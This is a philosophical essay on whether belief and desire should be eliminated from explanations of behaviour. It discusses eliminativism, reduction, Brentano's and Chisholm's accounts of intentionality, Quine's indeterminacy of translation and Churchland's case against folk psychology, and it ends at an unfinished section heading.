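# Should belief and desire be eliminated from explanations of behaviour? Intentional vocabulary, aboutness and their application to AI

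## Explaining behaviour by belief and desire, and what elimination would mean

People usually explain what someone does by what she believes and wants. To explain why a woman picks up an umbrella as she leaves the house, it is enough to say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Courts, historians and novelists rely on explanations of this form, and people extend them to animals, companies and computer programs. Eliminativism about belief and desire is the view that no such states exist, so explanations of this kind, however useful, are not true. Philosophers have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century, and much of the argument has been about what "eliminating" beliefs would mean.

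Believing, wanting and fearing that something is the case are what philosophers call propositional attitudes. The "that" clause gives the content of the state, which is what it represents. Attitude and content can vary separately. A gardener may hope that it will rain, and a cricketer may fear the same thing. Both attitude and content affect what people do. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she had believed that the day would stay fine, she would have left the umbrella at home, even with the same desire. Some eliminativists have also argued against sensations, but the dispute over belief and desire concerns states with content. Philosophers call a state's being about something its intentionality, and how a state can be about anything at all is a puzzle in its own right.

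Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. The umbrella case relies on one of its generalisations. William Ramsey's *Eliminative Materialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states roughly that someone who desires X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. William Lycan, a critic of eliminativism, names some of these conditions, such as having a better strategy or a competing desire or motive. Even in their absence, the prediction is only that the person will try. So the generalisation still holds if the woman leaves the umbrella behind because she has a good raincoat, or because she would be embarrassed to carry that particular umbrella. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance.

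An explanation by belief cites a state that has both a causal role and content. For example, a glance at the sky causes a belief with the content that it will rain, and this belief, together with a desire to stay dry, leads someone to pick up an umbrella. An eliminativist can deny that anything in a person has the right causal role, that anything in a person has content, or that any one thing has both.

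In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people's conception of their own minds might be a primitive theory inherited from their culture. Most eliminativists start from this suggestion, though Sellars himself thought the theory correct. Beliefs would then be posits, which people don't observe directly but assume in order to explain what they do observe, and posits can turn out not to exist. Ramsey points out that eliminativists don't need to assume that this conception is a theory. They need only claim that people have a concept of belief, that the concept carries some requirements, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, are presumably not part of any quasi-scientific theory, but that gives us no reason to think they might exist.

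### Existence, science and everyday talk

The debate over elimination involves three easily confused questions: whether beliefs exist, whether a mature science of behaviour should mention them, and whether people should go on talking about them at home and in court. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Someone may expect that neuroscience will never use the word "belief" and still be sure that people have beliefs. Ramsey describes an instrumentalist who takes the reverse position, denying that some kind of thing exists but wanting scientists to keep invoking it because it is convenient. People could also keep talking about beliefs in everyday life even if science rejected them, just as astronomers still say that the sun rises.

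Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, separated the claim that we could drop mental vocabulary without losing explanatory power from the claim that we ought to drop it. Whether later generations will actually drop it is a sociological question, which they thought irrelevant to both claims.

### Light, demons and weeds

As physicists came to understand electromagnetic radiation, their conception of light changed a great deal, but they never concluded that light does not exist. They identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. This is the standard example of reduction, the identification of a kind named in one vocabulary with a kind named in a more basic one. People once explained some strange behaviour by demonic possession, but nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is at all like a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers.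 We therefore say that there were never any demons, rather than that demons turned out to be a neurological condition.

Steven Savitt gave the contrast its usual names in the mid-1970s. A theory change is ontologically conservative if the new theory keeps the old one's entities, perhaps under heavily revised descriptions, and ontologically radical if it discards them. Reductionists expect a conservative change for belief, and eliminativists expect a radical one. If belief is like light, scientists may one day discover what the woman's belief about the rain was. But if belief is like demons, "she believes it will rain" was false of her, just as "he is possessed" was false of the patient, although something in her head certainly made her pick up the umbrella.

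David Lewis's 1972 work on how mental terms get their meaning offers one way to decide whether a change is conservative or radical. On his approach, we collect the platitudes about belief and look for the state that best fits them. If a state more or less fits, it is belief, and if nothing comes close, there is no such thing as belief. But Stephen Stich, who had published a book-length case against belief in 1983, came to think in the 1990s that there is no principled way to fix how much mismatch is too much, and therefore no clear answer to whether a given change is conservative or radical. Ramsey replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we do not need an agreed theory of reference to know that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. He is right about those terms, but they are easy cases, and belief may well be a hard one, where the lack of a standard matters.

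Many theories in the history of science were neither carried over smoothly nor thrown out whole, and "revisionary materialism" is the expectation that folk psychology will go the same way. Lycan gives the example of a granite boulder, which physicists have found to be almost entirely empty space. One could therefore say that it is not solid after all. Yet it is hard and impenetrable, and anyone who splits it finds only more boulder. The discovery forced people to distinguish two senses of "solid". Lycan allows that science might one day do the same to "believe", leaving a superficial sense in which people plainly do believe things and a more committal one in which perhaps they do not. He does not think that any argument so far has established even this much.

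Kind dissolution means dropping a category from science because it groups its members badly, while granting that the members exist. Weeds are an example. They are real plants, and a gardener can be right that a bed is full of them. But what counts as a weed depends on what people want in their gardens, and the category cuts across the kinds that botanists recognise, so botany has no use for it. Paul Griffiths proposed dissolving the category of emotion in 1997. He argued that the word covers automatic responses with an evolutionary basis (such as fear), "higher cognitive" emotions (such as shame) and a class of social constructions, and that these almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms. Edouard Machery argued similarly that psychologists should stop speaking of concepts and speak instead of prototypes, exemplars and theories, which are different ways of storing information about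 a category.

Stich's case against belief in 1983 was largely of this type as well. Folk psychology sorts beliefs by what they are about. Stich objected that this way of sorting is vague, breaks down for very young children and some people with mental illness, and ignores differences that affect what a state causes. He wanted psychologists to sort cognitive states by their syntactic or physical properties (roughly, their form), regardless of what the states are about. As he noticed himself, even if belief is a poor scientific category, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs, since chairs and clothes are poor scientific categories too and they exist.

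Machery calls his position "scientific eliminativism". Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t*, thinks this label is a mistake and replaces it with "kind dissolution". A category that has members but is of no use to science differs in kind from a category with no members. Doctors no longer diagnose consumption, but patients once diagnosed with it really had the disease, which we now call tuberculosis. By Savitt's test, breaking up a category is therefore a conservative change, and calling it eliminativism invites people to confuse elimination with reduction again. Ramsey also finds it ironic that writers who object to unlike things sharing a label have given their own view a label that belongs to a different one.

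In the most recent reply to Ramsey, *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) argues on historical grounds that the founders of eliminativism were mainly concerned with how to revise, replace or retire psychological terms under pressure from science. For them, denying that something exists was one possible result of that process. On this reading, the proposals about emotion and concepts continue the original programme, and Ramsey's definition is so strict that hardly any of the famous eliminativists satisfies it. Tümkaya may well be right about the history, but there is a practical reason to keep the word "eliminativism" for the denial of existence. Evidence that belief is a messy category is not evidence that the woman had no belief about the rain, and using one word for both conclusions makes them easy to confuse.

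### Quine's doubt, and the demand for a choice

W. V. Quine doubted that eliminating mental states differs much from reducing them to bodily states. In *Word and Object* (1960) he remarked of mental states that "the bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then asked whether a physicalist who reasons like this has repudiated mental states or has given a theory of them as bodily states, and he concluded that the distinction between an "eliminative" and an "explicative" physicalism is unreal.

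Quine used "explication" to mean replacing a troublesome notion with a clear one that serves the same purposes. *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2020) describes his model for this, the mathematicians' treatment of the ordered pair. Mathematicians need pairs in which order counts, so that ⟨a, b⟩ = ⟨c, d⟩ exactly when a = c and b = d. Philosophers had worried about what sort of object such a pair could be. Kuratowski took ⟨a, b⟩ to be the set {{a}, {a, b}}, and Wiener had earlier used {{{a}, ∅}, {{b}}}. Both satisfy the condition, but they are different sets, so they cannot both be what everybody had meant by an ordered pair. Quine thought it made no difference whether we say that Kuratowski discovered what ordered pairs are or that he showed we can do without them, because the sets do everything that anyone wanted from pairs. If some bodily state did everything that we want from the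 belief that it will rain, we could likewise say either that the belief is that state or that there is only the state.

Lycan and Pappas insisted on a choice. Their target was a theory of sensations that Richard Rorty had published in 1965, on which a word like "sensation" denotes brain processes and yet there are, strictly, no sensations. Lycan and Pappas argued that no such middle position exists. The argument depends only on how nouns work, so "belief" can stand in for "sensation" throughout:

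1. Either the meaning of "belief" rules out that beliefs are physical states, or it does not.
2. Suppose that it does. If everything that exists is physical, nothing answers to the word, and there are no beliefs. This is outright elimination.
3. Suppose that it does not, and that the word denotes certain brain states, as the middle position has it. Those brain states exist. An English sentence of the form "There are Xs" is true if the things that the noun denotes exist. So there are beliefs, and they are brain states. This is reduction.

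They added a test that is easier to apply than the argument. The test is whether people who used the old vocabulary were saying false things. Those who explained heat by a caloric fluid were, but those who talked about tables before anyone knew of molecules were not. Someone who wants to eliminate beliefs has to say which case "she believes it will rain" resembles. An eliminativist who replies that this remark is neutral about what beliefs are has become a reductionist, because the remark can then be true whatever beliefs turn out to be. In the same way, "there is a table in the kitchen" is neutral between a chemist's account of tables and Bishop Berkeley's view that they are bundles of ideas.

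Readers disagree about where Quine stood. Lycan and Pappas counted him as an outright eliminativist, and noted that James Cornman, who coined the term "eliminative materialism", put him in the middle position. Tümkaya holds that Quine saw the distinction but disputed its importance. The choice between eliminating something and identifying it with its replacement does seem unimportant for ordered pairs. No theorem about pairs became false when Kuratowski's definition was introduced, because the definition matches the original notion on everything that matters. The choice did matter for demons, which had no such counterpart. Quine spoke of a mental state and its "physical concomitant", and so assumed that each mental state has a bodily counterpart. His indifference is therefore reasonable only if brains contain states that correspond fairly well to beliefs. The eliminativists of the 1980s denied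 this, most famously Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, on the ground that folk psychology is a badly false theory.

### What an argument for elimination needs

To argue that there are no beliefs, one must show both that anyone who believes something must be in a state of some type F and that science has found no such states. Lycan argues that it is hard to find an F that makes both claims plausible. Science can easily refute the claim that believers have a live turtle in their brains, but nobody would accept that having one is part of what belief is. A disposition to assert what one believes, other things being equal, is plausibly part of what the word means, but it is hard to see how a brain scanner could show that no one has such dispositions. An intermediate candidate is that some inner state of the person has the content of the belief. Scientific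 findings might conceivably bear on this, but some behaviourists have denied that beliefs are inner states, apparently without contradicting themselves.

Lycan concludes that the requirement will always be a philosophical premise, and that no such premise could be more credible than the everyday claim that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. His argument follows G. E. Moore, who told philosophers sceptical of material objects that he was surer of having hands than they could be of their premises. Both Moore and Lycan accept that science can overturn common sense, as astronomy did about the shape of the earth.

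This seems a good reason to ask any eliminativist where the requirement comes from. It is less clear how much more it achieves. The case against demons also needed a premise about what a demon would have to be, and no one thinks that premise too weak to support the conclusion. Lycan replies that belief in demons was never something every normal person relied on every day. That is true, but people may rely every day only on the superficial sense of "believe", the one that corresponds to the boulder's being hard. Granny can want her beer without it being obvious that a distinct inner state with its own content moved her towards the sofa, which is a further claim.

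### The main positions

Realists hold that the woman really is in a state of believing that it will rain, and that this state helps to cause what she does. Reductionists agree and add that the state belongs to a kind that a more basic science can identify, perhaps a type of brain state or computational state. Non-reductive physicalists hold that her belief is physical but that the kind "belief that it will rain" matches no physical kind. The best-known version of this view is Donald Davidson's anomalous monism. According to *Quine, Ontology, and Physicalism*, Quine accepted a qualified form of it in his Kant lectures, which makes him even harder to classify.

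Interpretivists hold that to have the belief is to behave overall in a way that a good interpreter would make sense of by ascribing it, so they do not look for a separate inner item. Fictionalists regard the ascription as useful make-believe that picks out a pattern in her behaviour. Eliminativists say that there are no beliefs. Fictionalists and eliminativists agree that the neighbour's explanation names nothing real, but they disagree about what the neighbour was doing. Eliminativists compare the explanation to a fourteenth-century diagnosis of possession, which people meant literally and which was false, while fictionalists compare it to saying that someone has a broken heart, which is not meant literally and so cannot be refuted by examining the heart.

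## What it is for a state to be about something

The belief that it will rain is about rain that has not fallen yet and may never fall. This feature of mental states is called intentionality, or aboutness. Franz Brentano, who brought it into modern philosophy, thought that it separates the mental from the physical. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he wrote that every mental phenomenon has "reference to a content, direction toward an object", and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. To judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love or hate is to love or hate something. *Intentionality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow that can be aimed at different targets. Intending to do something is only one example of intentionality, which fears, hopes and memories also have.

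Brentano also spoke of the "intentional inexistence" of the object, and readers still disagree about what he meant. He may have meant that the object exists in the mind, that the mind can be directed at things that do not exist, or both. PhilPapers' *Brentano* says the 1874 passage can naturally be read as being about objects that exist only in the mind, and notes a dispute over whether he had changed his view by 1911. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytic philosophers in particular have misread him.

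### Thinking of what does not exist

If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist. But Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, which does not exist. Three plausible claims therefore conflict: that thinking of something is a relation between a thinker and what she thinks of, that a relation holds only between things that exist, and that people think of things that do not exist. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano observed that only the thinker has to exist, and suggested that thinking of something might be better called "quasi-relational".

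Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, denied that relations hold only between things that exist. On his view, the fountain of youth is an object, and really is a fountain, but lacks existence. Bertrand Russell rejected this view because it also counts round squares as objects. He analysed "Pegasus does not exist" as the claim that there is no unique winged horse, which can be true without being about Pegasus. Treating Ponce de León's search as a relation to an idea in his own mind, which did exist, misdescribes what he was looking for, since he already had the idea.

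The same kind of difficulty arises for things that do exist. A historian's belief about Caesar is a state of the historian, here and now, yet it seems essential to that belief that it concerns a man who died two thousand years ago. Unlike kissing Caesar, having a belief about him doesn't require being near him.

### Intentionality and intensionality

Intentionality (with a *t*), a feature of states such as beliefs, is often confused with intensionality (with an *s*), a feature of sentences.

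The extension of a phrase is the set of things it is true of. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but have the same extension, because every creature with either organ has the other. In most sentences, we can swap one name for another name of the same thing without changing whether the sentence is true. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for the planet Venus, so if Hesperus is shining then Phosphorus is shining. A context is intensional if such a swap can make a true sentence false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Ava sees Hesperus shining and thinks that "Phosphorus" names some other planet, so "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true but "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false.

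Reports of intentional states are often intensional, but we can report the same state in a way that is not. Suppose we say that there is a planet which Ava believes to be shining. That planet is Venus, also called Hesperus and Phosphorus, and our report stays true whichever name we use for it. Ava's belief is about Venus whether we report it this way or intensionally, so the intensionality belongs to the report rather than the belief.

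### Chisholm's three tests

In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about the sentences we need to describe minds. He gave three tests and called a sentence "intentional" if it passes any one of them.

The existence test applies to sentences that contain a name or description. A sentence passes if neither it nor its denial implies that something fits the name or description, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, because he could have looked, or not looked, whether or not any honest men existed. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because it implies that there is a tub.

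The truth test applies to sentences with an embedded clause. A sentence passes if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails because it implies that he went. The condition on denials excludes sentences like "he is able to visit India", which does not imply that he goes, but whose denial, "he is not able to visit India", implies that he does not.

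The substitution test compares a sentence A, which contains a name, with a sentence B, which differs only in using another name or description of the same thing. A passes if it does not imply B, even when combined with the statement that the two expressions pick out the same thing. "In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command" passes. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Knowing and seeing fail the truth test, since nobody can know that Eisenhower is in command unless he is, so Chisholm needed the substitution test to cover them.

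On Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis, then, we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we need nowhere else. He added the special terms because we could avoid intentional sentences by inventing vocabulary. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, for example, we could say that his "perceptual environment" is "deer-inclusive". The new sentence meets none of the tests for being intentional, but no one has a use for "deer-inclusive" outside psychology.

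Chisholm knew that some sentences about machines pass his tests, such as "the cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He replied that we can paraphrase them, in this case by saying that if you press the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12". He was less sure about "some lizards look like dragons", and was willing to exempt comparisons from his thesis.

"Necessarily" is a harder case. It is necessarily true that eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets. But it is not necessarily true that the number of planets is greater than seven, because the solar system could have formed with fewer. The sentence about eight therefore passes the substitution test, though it has nothing to do with anyone's mind. Sentences about chance cause similar trouble for the truth test. "There is an even chance that this atom will decay within the hour" does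 not imply that the atom will decay, or that it will not, and neither does its denial. One could use Chisholm's method to paraphrase this as a remark about how many such atoms decay in an hour, but it is controversial whether the two mean the same.

*Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* separates two claims that Chisholm made in different places. The first is that all and only psychological sentences are intentional, and the second is that no intentional sentence about the mind is equivalent to a non-intentional one. Sentences about necessity and chance count against the "only" in the first claim, but they don't affect the second, which is the one that matters for elimination. The second claim also needs a sound definition of "intentional", though, and some of Chisholm's definitions allow a sentence to be intentional when its negation is not. One could then make an intentional claim just by denying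 a non-intentional sentence. The thesis *Chisholm on Intentionality* concludes that nobody has yet found adequate criteria for intentionality.

### Why error matters

The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. If they indicate that the tree was ninety years old, then it was ninety, so "the rings indicate that the tree was ninety" fails the truth test. It may still pass the substitution test, because if the tree happened to be as old as the mayor, it would be odd to say that the rings indicate that the tree was as old as the mayor.

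In a bad year a tree may add two rings or none, and someone who counts the rings will then get its age wrong. The mistake is hers, because the rings are just a result of how the tree grew and were not meant to show anything. A belief, however, can itself be wrong. A woman who believes that it will rain has the same belief whether the afternoon turns out wet or dry, and if it is dry, her belief is false. That false belief explains why she is carrying an umbrella in the sunshine just as well as a true one would in the rain, and folk psychology constantly relies on such explanations. A theory of aboutness that leaves no room for error therefore applies at best to things like tree rings, and cannot account for the states that explain people's mistakes.

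Explaining what a word or state is about in a way that allows for error is surprisingly hard. Rudolf Carnap once proposed, roughly, that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund". On Carnap's definition, the fox meets the condition for being a "Hund", so Karl has made no mistake. It doesn't help to say that the condition is the one objects meet more often than not when Karl applies the word. If this was the only fox Karl ever met, then foxes do not meet the condition for his word "Fuchs". And if he believes in unicorns and once mistook a horse for one, then his word "Einhorn" is true of that horse.

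The obvious repair is to require that Karl *believe* the object meets the condition. This gets the cases right, but it uses belief to explain meaning, so we can no longer use meaning to explain belief. In reply, Carnap accepted that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

### Thoughts and road signs

Something can be wrong without having a mind. A road sign with a picture of a deer can be wrong if there are no deer for miles, and so can a fuel gauge stuck at "full". But the sign is about deer only because people use it to warn of deer. If they had agreed to use the same picture to mark a picnic area, it would have meant that instead. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if what it is about does not depend on anyone using or interpreting it. A driver's thought that there may be deer ahead seems to have original intentionality, at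 least in that nobody had to adopt a convention before she could think it.

Chisholm relied on this distinction, though he did not use these labels. He quoted Moritz Schlick's remark that meaning does not inhere in sentences and has to be bestowed on them. He also quoted John Hospers, who compared a sentence's meaning to moonlight, which comes from the sun. This is why Chisholm rejected A. J. Ayer's attempt to explain thoughts in terms of words. Ayer suggested that believing there are unicorns consists partly in being disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. But a word refers to unicorns only if people use it to refer to them, so we still have to explain what it is for people to do that.

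If all intentionality were derived, it is hard to see where any of it would come from, so a realist about belief will want some states to have original intentionality. Interpretivists hold that belief itself depends on interpretation, so they can doubt that thoughts differ from road signs as much as this suggests.

### The argument from aboutness to elimination

There is a short argument from these points to a form of eliminativism:

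1. We cannot translate the intentional idiom of believing, wanting and meaning into a physical idiom.
2. Science needs only a physical idiom.
3. So the intentional idiom has no place in science.

Chisholm supports the claim about translation by describing attempts that failed. Besides Carnap's definition, he considered the idea that one thing is a sign of another if it affects a subject as the other would. For example, a bell would be a sign of food to a dog that has learned to expect food when it rings. If the effects only have to be similar in some respect, then everything is a sign of everything, since every stimulus causes some neural activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, then it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it. And if it must have effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

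Chisholm thought that expectation was the most promising place to look for a counterexample to Brentano's thesis. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. We might try to describe this without intentional words by saying that he is in a bodily state which would be fulfilled if he met her there, or disrupted if he did not. But he could meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet her at the station while believing it to be the bus terminal, and be surprised. We can deal with each case by adding what Jones takes or believes to be so, but this brings back the intentional words we were trying to avoid. Chisholm allowed that the simple expectations of infants and animals might one day be described without such words, and claimed only that Brentano's thesis was justified until someone succeeded. The later causal and teleological theories of content are attempts to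 explain intentional states in non-intentional terms.

In section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960), Quine accepted the claim about translation and credited it to Brentano as Chisholm had developed it. Simpson, in *Brentano y Quine*, notes that this linguistic thesis is not Brentano's original one, which was about mental events themselves. Brentano, Chisholm and Quine agree that what is distinctive of the mental does not reduce to the physical, but they disagree about what follows. Brentano accepted that mental states are real, and took their distinctiveness to give psychology its own subject matter. Chisholm likewise concluded that some psychological phenomena are unlike anything purely physical. On their view, a science that used only physical vocabulary would leave something out. Quine wrote that one may take Brentano's thesis to show either that intentional idioms are indispensable and deserve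 a science of their own, or that they are baseless and such a science is empty, and he took the second view.

Part of Quine's reason was that attributing a belief is too much like acting. When we quote someone's exact words, we report a physical event, much as we might report a bird call. When we report what they said in our own words, we imagine ourselves in their state of mind and say what would come naturally to us in it. Quine thought that we do something similar when we ascribe beliefs and wishes, even to a mouse. How closely the report must match the original depends on our purpose in making it. If a colleague says that she would rather not chair the meeting, "She said she won't do it" may be accurate enough for someone looking for a volunteer but false at a disciplinary hearing. Quine thought that sometimes we cannot say whether such a report is true, even if we know everything about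 the circumstances.

In the section, titled "The double standard", he did not want people to stop using the idioms of belief and desire in daily life, where he held that they are here to stay. He banned them only from the notation for describing "the true and ultimate structure of reality", which was to mention just the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. This goes beyond the argument above, whose conclusion is about what science should say. That conclusion implies that there are no beliefs only if we add that the language of science covers everything there is.

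Both premises are open to question. Nobody could have discovered what light is by translating the word "light", so failure to define belief in physical terms does not show that beliefs are not physical states. Davidson's anomalous monism relies on the possibility that they are physical but cannot be defined that way. The premise about science depends on what counts as physical vocabulary. If only the vocabulary of physics counts, the premise seems false, because biologists have no translation of "predator" into physics and do not need one. If the vocabulary is broad enough to include "predator", we need some further reason to exclude "belief". *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality* objects along these lines that Quine rejects too much, because one can have a science of the intentional without accepting Brentano's account of it. Quine's further reason was the indeterminacy of translation.

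### "Gavagai"

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit". She works out which responses express assent and which express dissent, and then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a speaker at a time, as the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. If "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning for the speaker as "Rabbit" has for the linguist, her guess about the sentence is correct.

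This does not settle what the word "gavagai" is true of. It might be true of rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she has to decide which of the speaker's expressions means "is the same as". If she instead translates that expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answers will support the view that "gavagai" is true of rabbit stages.

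Quine calls such decisions analytical hypotheses. He argues that two linguists could adopt different sets of them, each fitting everything that speakers are disposed to say, and produce conflicting translations. The conflict would extend to whole sentences, especially theoretical ones, and the rival translations might even differ in truth value. In Quine's view neither linguist would be wrong, because there is no fact about which translation is correct. The rabbit example does not establish all of this, since the sentence "Gavagai" has the same translation on every scheme. Quine admitted that he had not worked out two complete rival schemes, which would take as much effort as translating a language twice.

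Without the indeterminacy of translation, the failure to translate intentional idioms into physical ones might only show, as Brentano thought, that a physical description is incomplete. Given indeterminacy, Quine can say that the physical description leaves nothing out. If it were settled what the speaker believes, we could translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" if and only if he is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. So if nothing settles the translation, nothing settles the belief. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) also links the two, noting that one way to find out what a person believes is to translate his language and ask him, and that if the evidence leaves the translation open, it leaves the belief open too.

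A natural reply is that every interesting theory goes beyond the evidence. Two physical theories may fit all possible observations, and we do not conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine agreed that physical theory is underdetermined in this way, but he denied that translation is "no worse off than truth in physics". We always assess claims in physics from within a theory we already accept, so it hardly matters that truth is relative to a theory. But when we wonder what a foreigner meant, we have not already adopted a particular set of analytical hypotheses, and different sets give different answers.

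This seems to explain why we notice the relativity more in one case than in the other, but it is less clear whether it shows that translation lacks facts of its own. To show that, Quine needs to say that once we have fixed the physical facts, including everyone's dispositions to speak, no other facts could decide between the linguists. Brentano would have denied this, so against him Quine would be assuming what he needs to prove. Someone who already thinks that all facts are physical is in a more difficult position, because she has to find physical facts that favour rabbits over rabbit stages.

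A physicalist might look for facts about meaning in the brain, since Quine's evidence was only about stimulation and speech. Quine considered a bilingual speaker whose translations correspond to something in his nerves, and replied that another bilingual could translate differently and yet speak each language in just the same way. But speaking alike doesn't show that they mean the same thing, unless we already accept that meaning is nothing more than dispositions to speak. She could also appeal to the past causes of a speaker's states, or to what those states are for.

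If no such facts turn up, Quine cannot say of beliefs what he says of mental states later in the same book, that eliminating them differs little from identifying them with bodily states. His examples there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, were pain and anger. A bodily state might well stand in for pain. But if nothing determines what a person believes, no bodily state can stand in for the belief that it will rain rather than some other belief that fits her behaviour equally well.

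## The argument that folk psychology is a false theory

Quine's case against belief depends on the indeterminacy of translation. In 1981, in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes", Paul Churchland argued against belief without relying on any such thesis. He proposed to judge beliefs and desires as we judge the posits of any other theory, by how well the theory has done. The argument has three premises:

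1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are among its posits.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. The posits of radically false theories do not exist.

It follows that there are no beliefs or desires. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, attribute this conclusion to eliminativists in general, but in 1981 Churchland claimed only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and allowed that neuroscientists might yet reduce it.

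### Whether folk psychology is a theory

The first premise goes back to Sellars's suggestion, in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), that our conception of the mind is an inherited theory. Philosophers now call a view of this kind the theory-theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, it holds that we use a theory of human behaviour to read other people's minds. Many realists about belief also accept the theory-theory.

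Churchland's main argument for the theory-theory is that it solves several problems at once. People are very good at explaining and predicting each other's behaviour. Explanation requires at least rough laws, and we can write down the laws that people seem to use. For example, if someone fears that p, she wants p to be false, and if someone hopes that p and then discovers that p, she is pleased. The theory-theory also explains how we can know that other people have minds. The claim that a neighbour has beliefs is a hypothesis, which we accept because it explains her behaviour better than rival hypotheses do. A Martian with a very different psychology could accept the same hypothesis about us for the same reason.

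Churchland applied this argument to our knowledge of our own minds as well. He held that introspection is a learned habit of describing our inner states in the terms of folk psychology, so someone who is certain that he has beliefs may be as wrong as the ancient observers who were certain they saw the heavens turn. Critics of eliminativism often appeal to introspection, but experimental work by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 gave independent reason to doubt its reliability.

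Churchland thought that the theory-theory even removed the mystery from intentionality. He compared laws like these:

- For any x, f and m, if x has a mass of m and a net force of f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.
- For any x, p and q, if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then x believes that q, barring confusion, distraction and so on.

The law about mass relies on an arithmetical relation between numbers, and the law about belief relies on a logical relation between propositions. "Believes that p" therefore works much like "has a mass of m", and Churchland concluded that intentionality is just a structural feature of the concepts of folk psychology. The similarity is real, but a stone with a mass of five kilograms is not about the number five and cannot be mistaken, whereas a belief that it will rain can be false. So the comparison does not explain how a state can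 be about something and misrepresent it.

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Ryle deny that folk psychology is a quasi-scientific theory, or that it treats beliefs as separate inner causes of behaviour. We talk about what people believe and want to warn, promise and congratulate, as well as to predict. In *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, Van der Burg and Eardley (2000) accept that the eliminativist's argument is valid but reject the premise that folk psychology is such a theory. Churchland had already argued in 1993 that folk theories usually have many uses besides explanation, and are still theories. People presumably also used talk of demons to warn and accuse each other, and that was no evidence that demons existed.

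Another objection is that folk psychology describes how a rational person should think, so no description of neurons could replace it. Churchland attributed views of this kind to Daniel Dennett, Karl Popper and Joseph Margolis. He replied that a law can rely on logical relations without being a norm, just as the gas law relies on arithmetical ones. In his view, norms come in only because we happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes. One pattern that nobody regards as an ideal is that people who want something with all their heart are usually shattered when they learn that they will not get it.

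Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman offered an alternative called the simulation theory. Suppose you want to predict whether a colleague will accept a job abroad. On their view, you imagine having her beliefs and desires and use your own decision-making to see what you would decide, without acting on it, rather than applying laws to her. If they are right, we have no theory of mind that could turn out to be false. Both sides have cited studies of children. Gordon pointed out that three-year-olds have trouble attributing false beliefs, as we would expect if they were attributing their own knowledge to others. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that children's understanding of minds goes through stages like those of someone acquiring a theory.

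Ramsey replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who simulate others still have a concept of belief, which is all that eliminativists need. The decision-making machinery they use might even run on states very unlike beliefs, which they mistake for beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft also argue that "folk psychology" can mean either information in people's heads that they use to predict each other, or a theory implicit in what they say about minds. Simulation theorists deny that people need this information, but the implicit theory could still be false.

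Ramsey's reply seems correct, but it makes some of Churchland's evidence irrelevant. Failing to explain something, such as sleep, is a fault in a theory but not in a concept. If all we have is a concept of belief with certain requirements, the question is whether anything meets them. Of Churchland's main grounds, only the poor fit between folk psychology and neuroscience bears directly on that question.

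### Explanatory failure, stagnation and isolation

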